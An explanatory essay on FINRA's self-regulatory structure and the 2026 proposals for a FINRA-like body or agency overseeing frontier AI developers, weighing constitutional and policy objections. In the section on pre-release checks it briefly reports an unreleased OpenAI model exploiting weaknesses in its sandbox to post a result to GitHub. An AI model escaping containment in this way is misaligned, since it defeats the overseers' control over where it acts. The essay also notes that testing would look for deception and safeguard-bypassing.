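# Self-regulation by a private body as a model for governing frontier AI developers, and the constitutional objections to it

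## What is a self-regulatory body, and how does FINRA work?

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026 Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, members of the Trump administration and several scholars proposed a similar body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that AI companies and legislators have taken up the idea, and warns Congress against copying FINRA wholesale.

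### From trade code to government agency

A voluntary trade code is one of the loosest forms of self-regulation. Companies agree on rules among themselves, and a company that dislikes them can leave or never join. The Frontier Model Forum, through which most leading AI developers coordinate on risk management, works this way. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the forum has no statutory backing, compulsory membership or government oversight.

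Standards bodies go a little further. Their committees write technical standards that a government agency may later adopt as law, though the agency then enforces them. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016) distinguishes both of these from "audited self-regulation," in which the industry itself can issue binding law under a federal agency's oversight. A plainer term is "supervised SRO," meaning an SRO whose rules and penalties have legal force and are subject to approval or review by a government agency. FINRA is one. Hammond's other examples are the National Futures Association, which regulates derivatives firms, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the power grid.

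"Co-regulation" is a broader term for any arrangement in which government and industry share the work of setting, checking or enforcing rules. Supervised SROs are one example.

| | Who writes the rules | Who must obey | Who punishes | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trade code | The member companies | Companies that choose to join | The members, at most by exclusion | Nobody, short of a lawsuit under ordinary law |
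| Standards body | Technical committees | Nobody, until an agency adopts the standard | The agency | The agency, by declining to adopt |
| Supervised SRO | The SRO, subject to the agency's review | Everyone in that line of business | The SRO, and often the agency too | The agency, then the courts |
| Government agency | Public officials | Everyone the statute covers | The agency, or a court at its request | The courts and Congress |

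The biggest change comes at the third row, because a supervised SRO can put a company out of business, whereas a company expelled from a trade association can keep trading. Supervised SROs also differ from one another, since only some supervising agencies can rewrite an SRO's rules. Hammond finds that courts and scholars often overlook this difference.

### From the Buttonwood Agreement to 1975

American securities trading began at the voluntary end of this range. López-Bermúdez recounts in *Between Contract and Command* that twenty-four New York brokers pledged in 1792 to trade only with one another and to charge a commission of at least 0.25%. The pledge, called the Buttonwood Agreement, set a price floor as well as a code of conduct. By 1817 the brokers had a constitution, and they fined or excluded those who broke it.

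The crash of 1929 discredited self-policing by brokers as the market's only safeguard. Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the SEC but let the exchanges keep running most of their own affairs. In a remark quoted by the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the decade, said the exchanges would lead and government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and oiled, in the hope of never using it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with one another rather than on an exchange. Under that Act, the SEC approved the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor.

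The SEC's authority grew over the following decades as scandals accumulated, and in 1975 Congress wrote the change into law. It made more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC wider power to alter SRO rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation and expects the same to happen to an AI body. In 2007 NASD absorbed the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and took the name FINRA.

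### Legal form, members and money

FINRA is a Delaware membership corporation with no capital stock, and its earnings may not go to any member, according to its *Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc*. Its founders filed the original certificate on 3 September 1936, under the name Investment Bankers Conference, Inc., so the corporation is older than the Maloney Act. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) states that it is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers trade associations such as business leagues and chambers of commerce. FINRA is therefore neither a charity nor a government corporation. Its investor-education foundation is exempt separately under section 501(c)(4), which covers social-welfare organisations.

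FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. Thomas writes that broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account, have no other registration option. The Cato Institute makes the slightly weaker claim that membership is "practically indispensable for most". López-Bermúdez still defends FINRA partly on the grounds of consent, since each firm applies to join and agrees to the rules. Firms do agree, but one that refuses usually cannot operate as a broker-dealer.

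FINRA's members provide nearly all of its funding, and it receives no taxpayer money. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million, with a further $140 million for technology and other projects. Regulatory fees, which are mainly charges on a firm's gross income, number of registered staff and trading volume, bring in $1,089 million of the revenue. Another $420 million comes from user fees, such as those for qualification exams and registration, and $114 million from services FINRA performs under contract, mostly for stock exchanges. FINRA also owns an investment portfolio of about $1.9 billion. Its reserves originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, which NASD once owned. Investment returns supplied $222 million of FINRA's $253 million net income in 2025.

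A regulator funded by fines has a reason to find offences. FINRA addresses this by budgeting for no fine revenue, requiring board approval for every use of fine money, and barring fines from influencing staff pay. Fines still ease its budget, however. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines and $84.9 million in projects eligible for fine money, so fines covered most of a cost that fees or reserves would otherwise have had to meet. But they came to less than 5% of operating revenue.

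### The board

On 30 June 2026, FINRA's board had 23 members: 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. By August, FINRA listed 11 public governors. The number can change, but FINRA's certificate of incorporation requires public governors to outnumber industry governors.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting by size class: small firms elect three, mid-size firms one and large firms three. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) lists 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones in April, so a large firm's vote has about eighteen times the weight of a small firm's. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its own nominating committee recommends, and no government official appoints any industry or public governor.

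A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO, but may have had one in the past. In mid-2026 the public governors included a former finance chief of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC's trading and markets division. The chair, Scott Curtis, comes from the industry side. He is chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a firm that FINRA regulates, and large firms re-elected him in July 2026, according to FINRA.

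### How a rule gains legal force

A proposal that came before the SEC for a decision in spring 2026 is an example of how FINRA usually changes its rules. FINRA wanted to amend Rule 5110, which governs what brokerages may earn for helping companies sell new securities, and to widen some related exemptions. In an SRO, such drafts usually start in committees and working groups, where member firms have a say, and move up through the organisation to a board vote. FINRA then files the text with the SEC, along with a statement of its basis and purpose.

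SEC rules require an SRO to post its proposal online within two business days of filing it. By statute, the SEC then has 15 days from the posting to send a notice to the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. If the SEC misses that deadline, the posting date legally counts as the publication date, so the agency cannot delay a rule by failing to announce it.

Publication opens the proposal to public comment and starts the deadlines in section 19(b) of the Exchange Act, codified in *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, disapprove it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this period to 90 days. It needs good cause to approve the rule in the first 30 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. The SEC opened proceedings on Rule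 5110 on 23 April, according to FINRA's *SEC Requests Comment on Proposal to Facilitate Capital Formation* (2026), so the 180-day deadline and its possible extension apply to that proposal.

If the SEC lets a deadline pass without acting on a proposed rule, the rule counts as approved. Congress added this default in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It protects SROs from agency delay, but it also means that a privately written rule can bind an industry without any public official having decided to approve it.

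The test for approval is also narrow. The SEC must approve a proposed rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act, and must otherwise disapprove it. It cannot reject a lawful rule because it would prefer a different one. If it wants a different rule, it can use section 19(c) to add to, delete or change FINRA's rules through its own public rulemaking, with stated reasons. Any text the SEC inserts this way is still legally a FINRA rule.

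Three kinds of rule change take effect as soon as FINRA files them: interpretations of an existing rule, changes to fees, and administrative or other matters that the SEC has specified. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days of filing, but it must then open proceedings on whether to approve it. SEC (2026) published one such filing, a "non-controversial" cut in the waiting periods for retaking qualification exams. Another, listed under 23 November 2026 on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page, brings new overnight price bands into FINRA's rule on extraordinary market volatility.

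Not all changes on this track are minor, since a fee change can cost every member money from the first day. The SEC's power to suspend changes is meant for such cases, and the agency used it against an SRO's new fees for a market-data product (SEC, 2021). In an emergency, any rule can take effect at once if the SEC considers that necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly, and the SRO files it through the normal process afterwards.

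### Examinations, penalties and appeals

FINRA checks compliance through routine examinations, which it schedules by risk, and through investigations, which it opens in response to complaints or suspicions. In 2025 it conducted 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten member firms, and worked on more than 6,500 investigations. It barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, and it suspended four firms and expelled one. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. The single expulsion among 3,200 firms could reflect either good conduct or lenient regulation.

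In a contested case, FINRA's enforcement department brings the charge and a separate FINRA office, the Office of Hearing Officers, decides it. In some cases people from other member firms sit as adjudicators. A broker who loses can appeal to another FINRA body, the National Adjudicatory Council.

The SEC can then review FINRA's decision. FINRA must notify the agency of every final penalty, the broker has 30 days to ask for review, and the SEC can also take up a case on its own initiative. It considers whether the conduct occurred, whether it broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied those rules consistently with the purposes of the Act. It can uphold the penalty, set it aside or send the case back to FINRA, and it can reduce a penalty that it finds excessive or oppressive. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC orders otherwise. For an expelled firm this may matter more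 than the eventual ruling, because a brokerage that cannot trade during the review may go out of business before it ends. In a preliminary ruling in a case that Alpine Securities brought, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm through an expedited proceeding before the SEC had a chance to review the merits.

A broker who loses at the SEC can go to a federal court of appeals, but FINRA cannot sue to restore a penalty that the SEC has struck down. The process is slow. Hammond cites a case that took nearly four years to reach an appellate ruling, which then sent the matter back to the SEC. López-Bermúdez describes the SEC's review as *de novo*, meaning that the agency looks at the case afresh. But Hammond argues that supervising agencies tend to defer to their SROs and that courts then defer to the agencies, so nobody outside the industry examines the original decision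 closely. Part of her argument is out of date, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. That decision did not change the SEC's own deference to FINRA.

The SEC can also discipline FINRA itself. After a hearing, it may censure FINRA, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. It can remove a governor or officer who wilfully broke the law, wilfully abused the office or failed without good reason to enforce the rules, but not over a disagreement about policy.

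### The constitutional background

The US Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress makes the laws, the President carries them out and the courts decide cases under them. FINRA does a version of all three jobs when it writes rules for stockbrokers, investigates them and judges cases against them, but it belongs to none of the branches. Ordinary agencies such as the SEC also combine these functions, but the President appoints the SEC's commissioners with the Senate's consent, while FINRA's member firms or its board choose its governors. Courts have mostly tolerated private regulators because a public agency oversees them. In Hammond's account, this oversight "bears the entire weight" of the arrangement, so a legal challenge to a private regulator soon becomes an argument about how much control the agency really has.

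## What kinds of body have been proposed for frontier AI?

Congress has not given any organization FINRA-like authority over frontier AI developers. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to cooperate and improvised restrictions on particular models. Most of that year's proposals would replace both approaches with a standing procedure.

### The June order and the summer's restrictions

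At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it he asked AI companies to let the government preview powerful new models before their public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Participation is voluntary. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but the White House had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not see which models it covered or what would happen after a bad result.

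The administration was stricter with two companies. In June it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies said these measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, adds that Anthropic had limited its most capable model to a few cybersecurity partners since April, and widened access in July only after the federal government approved. By midsummer, officials could influence releases but had no settled procedure for doing so. Technology executives complained that the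 approach was ad hoc, and the July proposals for a private regulator address that complaint most directly.

### Google's FARO

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a supervised SRO funded by the industry, with a government agency holding an "ultimate veto". Google cites FINRA, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the American Medical Association and state bar associations as precedents, and links to Thomas's article. The American Medical Association is a poor fit because doctors can practise without joining it and state boards license them, so it has far less power over doctors than FINRA has over brokers.

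A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. Google would at first set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model. It treats that figure as a placeholder because computing power is a poor guide to danger. It wants the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology to replace the figure promptly with a measure of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

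The FARO's board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google doesn't specify. The body could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Google suggests that "any number of agencies" could supervise it, including the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments. This is a casual answer, because Hammond argues that the whole arrangement depends on the supervising agency.

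The FARO would check developers in two stages. In the first, each developer publishes its own safety framework, which sets risk thresholds and matching safeguards and covers security for unreleased models, plans for serious incidents, and internal oversight. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the developer followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer also attests to the FARO that it kept to the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Google calls these audits "procedural". A developer can pass them by setting undemanding thresholds and meeting them.

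Once the FARO has adopted common benchmarks and technical standards, auditors would move to "substantive" audits, which measure a developer's models against those standards. Google gives no date for this change.

Google would also limit what auditors see and what they can tell others. Auditors would review predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' summaries of a model's abilities and tests. A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google reasonably wants to protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers. But developers already publish many of their model cards, so if auditors saw little else, they would know little more than the public does. Google does not say whether the FARO could halt a release if a developer failed its audit or attested falsely.

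### Hassabis's Standards Body

In mid-July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a body that, unlike the FARO, would test models from the start. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he calls it a Standards Body and compares it to FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He wants federal oversight but doesn't name an agency to provide it.

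The Standards Body would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national-security testing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangerous capabilities, and look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Staff would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually build its own tests and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody can tune a model to pass.

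Such testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and Hassabis expects industry to supply most of the money. Unlike FINRA, a frontier AI body might have only half a dozen members, so while contributions remained voluntary, one unhappy company could withdraw a large share of the budget.

The scheme would cover a developer if its model crossed thresholds on benchmarks that the Standards Body chose, so the body would largely define its own jurisdiction. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the scheme could apply to frontier models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and run. A ban on US deployment would be hard to enforce against an open model that Americans can download from abroad.

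At first, developers would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could comply by sharing a model three days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective and robust, passing the review could quickly become mandatory for deploying a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when that point had been reached. He also says the Standards Body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. It would then be managing the pace of competition among its own members as well as testing their products.

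Claims Journal reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all praised the recommendations. But OpenAI had published a quite different plan six weeks earlier.

### The Bessent plan

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version. In July, people familiar with it told reporters that the new regulator would be independent and would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Wall Street firms, which fear AI-assisted hacking, would help set safety standards alongside the AI companies. Nobody outside the government knew what the body would test, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do, according to Claims Journal.

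In September Gadinis described the Treasury's idea as a "FINRA for AI" that would report to a Treasury official. Either the plan had changed or one of the accounts is mistaken. Who supervises the body matters because the SEC has supervised self-regulatory organizations for decades, and a Treasury official would be new to the work.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: public agencies with private evaluators

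OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), builds on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.

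CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, much as an SRO's rule counts as approved when the SEC misses its deadline. Outside firms would audit each large developer every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would conduct periodic technical reviews. OpenAI's first priority for those reviews is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

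Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of Google's, but the financial test would keep small companies out.

These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to start using an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable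 models, and would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer. Anthropic expects some companies to look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Anthropic's options for stopping a release include letting an agency fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To guard against abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, the agency could act only on listed violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or its evaluator. A private evaluator's judgement could then lead to a public sanction, so Anthropic's design also gives private parties some power over releases.

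The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, likens Anthropic's approach to aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government that can block or reverse deployments that fail. Anthropic wants that power to exist eventually, but says policymakers could begin with something lighter.

### How the designs compare

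| | Google: FARO | Hassabis: Standards Body | Bessent plan (press accounts) | OpenAI: stronger CAISI | Anthropic: agency and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins or comes under it | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOPs, later a capability test | Developers above benchmark thresholds | Leading developers; exact line unclear | Developers of the most capable models | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOPs and a financial threshold |
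| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for audits | Developers, government or a pooled fund |
| Who supervises | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | A federal agency, still open | The SEC or a Treasury official | Commerce, through CAISI | A government agency, still open |
| What auditors or testers examine | Adherence to the company's own framework, later to common standards | Dangerous capabilities and deception | Unclear | Capabilities, safeguards and self-improvement | Four catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them |
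| When it becomes compulsory | No date | After the protocol proves itself | Unclear | Audits by law; CAISI tests once it has capacity | By law; outside evaluation within six months |
| Who can stop a release | Unclear | The Standards Body, in the compulsory stage | Unclear | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | An agency or court, under some options |

Whether a proposed body could stop a release does not depend on whether it is public or private. Hassabis would eventually let a private body do so, a power OpenAI would deny to a public one. A "FINRA for AI" could therefore be stricter than a government evaluator or much weaker, depending on which version Congress adopted.

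Google and Hassabis both leave out most of the features that make FINRA a supervised body. Neither explains how an agency would approve the proposed body's rules, what penalties the body could impose or where a punished company could appeal. Thomas proposes a more detailed design, and the Cato Institute prefers a different one.

The companies also disagree about preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants Congress to copy the elements these laws share into federal law and then preempt state laws on the same risks. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then wants preemption to be narrow. Google says only that the federal government should ultimately lead on national security.

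### What became of the White House plan

In July the Bessent plan seemed to be advancing. It had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and officials sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model and AI-related shares fell. On 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator. But one person familiar with the plan said Trump had not yet reviewed it.

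David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him, took the Chinese model as evidence for the opposite policy. Claims Journal reports his view that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models. His complaint was about approval in general, but it would also apply to a body that could block releases.

On 14 September, after several AI executives had called for slower development and a former Anthropic researcher had warned of human extinction, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, takes the remark to rule out an AI agency, though Trump was writing about guardrails in general. Gadinis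 argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Any AI regulator, including a private one that reports to a federal official, would therefore be under someone the President can fire at will.

Gadinis would rather copy the system for setting international accounting standards. An independent board writes those standards, and a group of securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but not its rules. Auditors would check AI developers against a similar written standard. This arrangement would protect the board from presidential pressure but remove most of the public control that a supervised SRO is under.

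Two weeks after his posts, Trump chose a much looser arrangement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
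- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three

The third layer resembles Google's procedural audits, but without a FARO to receive the reports. The auditor answers to the board of the company it audits, and no outside body can act on its findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a voluntary body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open turning its measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president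 praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Some Republicans in Congress wanted more. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, 2026). According to Gadinis, Thune favoured an office that could block a model's release.

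Members of Congress proposed several AI bills. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had followed by July. In September, Senator John Kennedy was promoting an AI kill switch, Senator Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley a safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By then the chance to pass anything before the November midterm elections was essentially gone, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

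As of December 2026, the debate has moved to the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Members have formed a bipartisan AI caucus, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told the magazine that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on companies' safety frameworks and incidents. Such requirements would be closer to the proposals in the OpenAI and Anthropic papers than to a FARO. Any bill that the present Congress leaves unfinished will lapse when its term ends, so supporters of every design will have to start again with new legislation, which the President has said he sees no need for.

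## Why give the job to an industry body instead of a government agency?

The heads of three leading American AI laboratories agree that frontier models need outside testing before release, but they disagree over who should have final authority, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis favours the FINRA model, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters of a private regulator therefore have to show both that frontier AI needs binding rules and that a private body would do better than an agency with similar money and powers.

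Thomas, a Harvard law student when he published his article in April 2026, makes the fullest case for an industry body. He bases it on competition among developers, their superior knowledge, the pace of change, and irreversible harms. His sequel, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), adds claims about pay and independence from the White House.

### Competition punishes the careful company

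Suppose companies A and B each choose between testing a new model thoroughly and rushing it out. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the company, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both tested.

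Suppose a rule takes 2 points from any company that rushes. A company that rushes then gets 2 points if its rival tests and −1 if its rival rushes. Testing still yields 3 and 0, so both companies test. Any penalty above 1 point would work if inspectors caught every violation, but it would have to exceed 2 if they caught only half.

Thomas gives two real examples. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut its testing time before release. A company has an interest in blaming its rivals when it abandons a promise, but these same companies now ask for rules that would bind all of them, as one would expect from the table.

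The result depends on the payoffs. If customers punished careless releases, so that rushing past a careful rival earned only 2, two careful companies would have no reason to start rushing, and a voluntary code might hold.

The table would be the same whoever imposed the penalty, so this argument supports compulsory common rules but not a private body in particular. Thomas adds that a statutory SRO lets rivals coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. But the antitrust problem arises mainly because the rivals would write the rules together. If an agency wrote them, each company could comply without agreeing on anything with the others.

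Both kinds of regulator would also struggle to reach developers abroad. A condition on selling in the American market could cover foreign companies that want to sell there, but Kahn points out in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that it would not stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

### The companies know more than the regulator

A regulator needs to know how a company trained its model, what data it used and how it tested the result. Thomas notes that much of this is either a trade secret or tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and may never write down. A statute can overcome trade secrecy by compelling a company to open its files and models, but it can do this for an agency as easily as for an SRO. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure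 agreements. An SRO without a statute behind it would also depend on that discretion.

Tacit knowledge is a better reason to involve the industry, because a regulator can only get it by working with the people who have it. Thomas would have developers lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. Government can borrow staff too, and OpenAI suggests temporary tours of duty at CAISI, but politics can block appointments. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies a candidate, an agency will have trouble finding people who understand frontier models.

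Even so, Thomas's argument that writing the rules requires industry's knowledge does not justify letting industry enforce them. He observes that the European Union's AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies composed mostly of industry participants, and he sees this as a step towards the SRO model, but public authorities enforce the Act. The Cato Institute would divide the work similarly. Private experts would do research, set standards, test and audit, while a government agency would either make decisions to punish a company or block a model, or promptly review them before they took effect.

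### Rules have to keep up with the models

Thomas writes that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, likewise contrasts laws that stay fixed for years with models that advance every few months. Ordinary agency rulemaking is faster than legislation but still slow, because the agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to the important ones before issuing a final rule.

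FINRA's full procedure can take eight months for a contested rule, which would be too slow for the quarterly test updates that Hassabis wants. An AI body would need something like FINRA's fast track for changes that take effect on filing. In April, Thomas proposed putting new benchmarks and testing protocols on such a track.

But in his July article, Thomas says that the supervisor must approve every new SRO rule, because the Constitution forbids private rules from taking effect without government approval. The two proposals are compatible only if a new benchmark does not count as a new rule. That may be true of a small correction to a test, but it is much less plausible for a benchmark that determines whether a company can release its model.

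Thomas also concedes that Congress could exempt an agency from the usual rulemaking timetable. The private body's speed advantage therefore depends on whether Congress is likely to grant that exemption, and supervision could erase much of it. As the Cato Institute points out, a loosely supervised private body may exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

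### Some harms come too late for a court or an insurer

If developers' own warnings are right, a model could help someone cause deaths that no later compensation could undo. Thomas concludes that checks must come before release. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must run further tests before deploying it. If the results are poor, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer deploys the model anyway, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) can suspend it and impose a fine.

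The example would work just as well with an agency in place of the SRO. It may also put the checkpoint too late. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it, to post a result on the public website GitHub. Thomas's July design would cover such cases by requiring safety evaluations for models developers use only internally.

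The main alternative to checks in advance is liability, which lets victims sue after the harm. But a company can lose only what it has. A developer worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, before a catastrophe happens, but Thomas replies that legislators or judges would first have to define a near miss, and that their definition would soon be out of date. He also considers making developers share liability for one another's disasters. This would give them a reason to watch each other, but he thinks it would recreate an SRO through private bargaining, without public participation.

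Insurance has a similar limit. Thomas reports that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion. Insurers also need good data to set prices and conditions, and in cybersecurity they lacked it for decades. Cyber insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks, mostly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates and a second login step. Thomas infers that insurance can eliminate the worst practices but is poor at finding the best ones.

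These are good reasons not to rely on liability or insurance alone for catastrophic risks, but they do not favour an SRO over an agency. Thomas's nuclear example points towards having both. The US nuclear industry created a self-regulatory body after the accident at Three Mile Island, but a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still monitors the plants closely. Regulation also does not have to replace lawsuits. Anthropic says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself protect a developer from liability.

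### Could an agency pay as well?

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a skilled AI engineer's pay, which is far above normal government pay. A hundred engineers at that salary would cost $100 million a year, less than a tenth of FINRA's operating expenses, so a fee on the industry could easily cover them. It is less clear whether a public agency could offer such salaries.

Thomas accepts that in theory Congress could give an agency its own pay scale, income from industry fees, quicker procedures and committees of industry experts. He replies that "Congress has never given a direct regulator these features" but has repeatedly given them to SROs.

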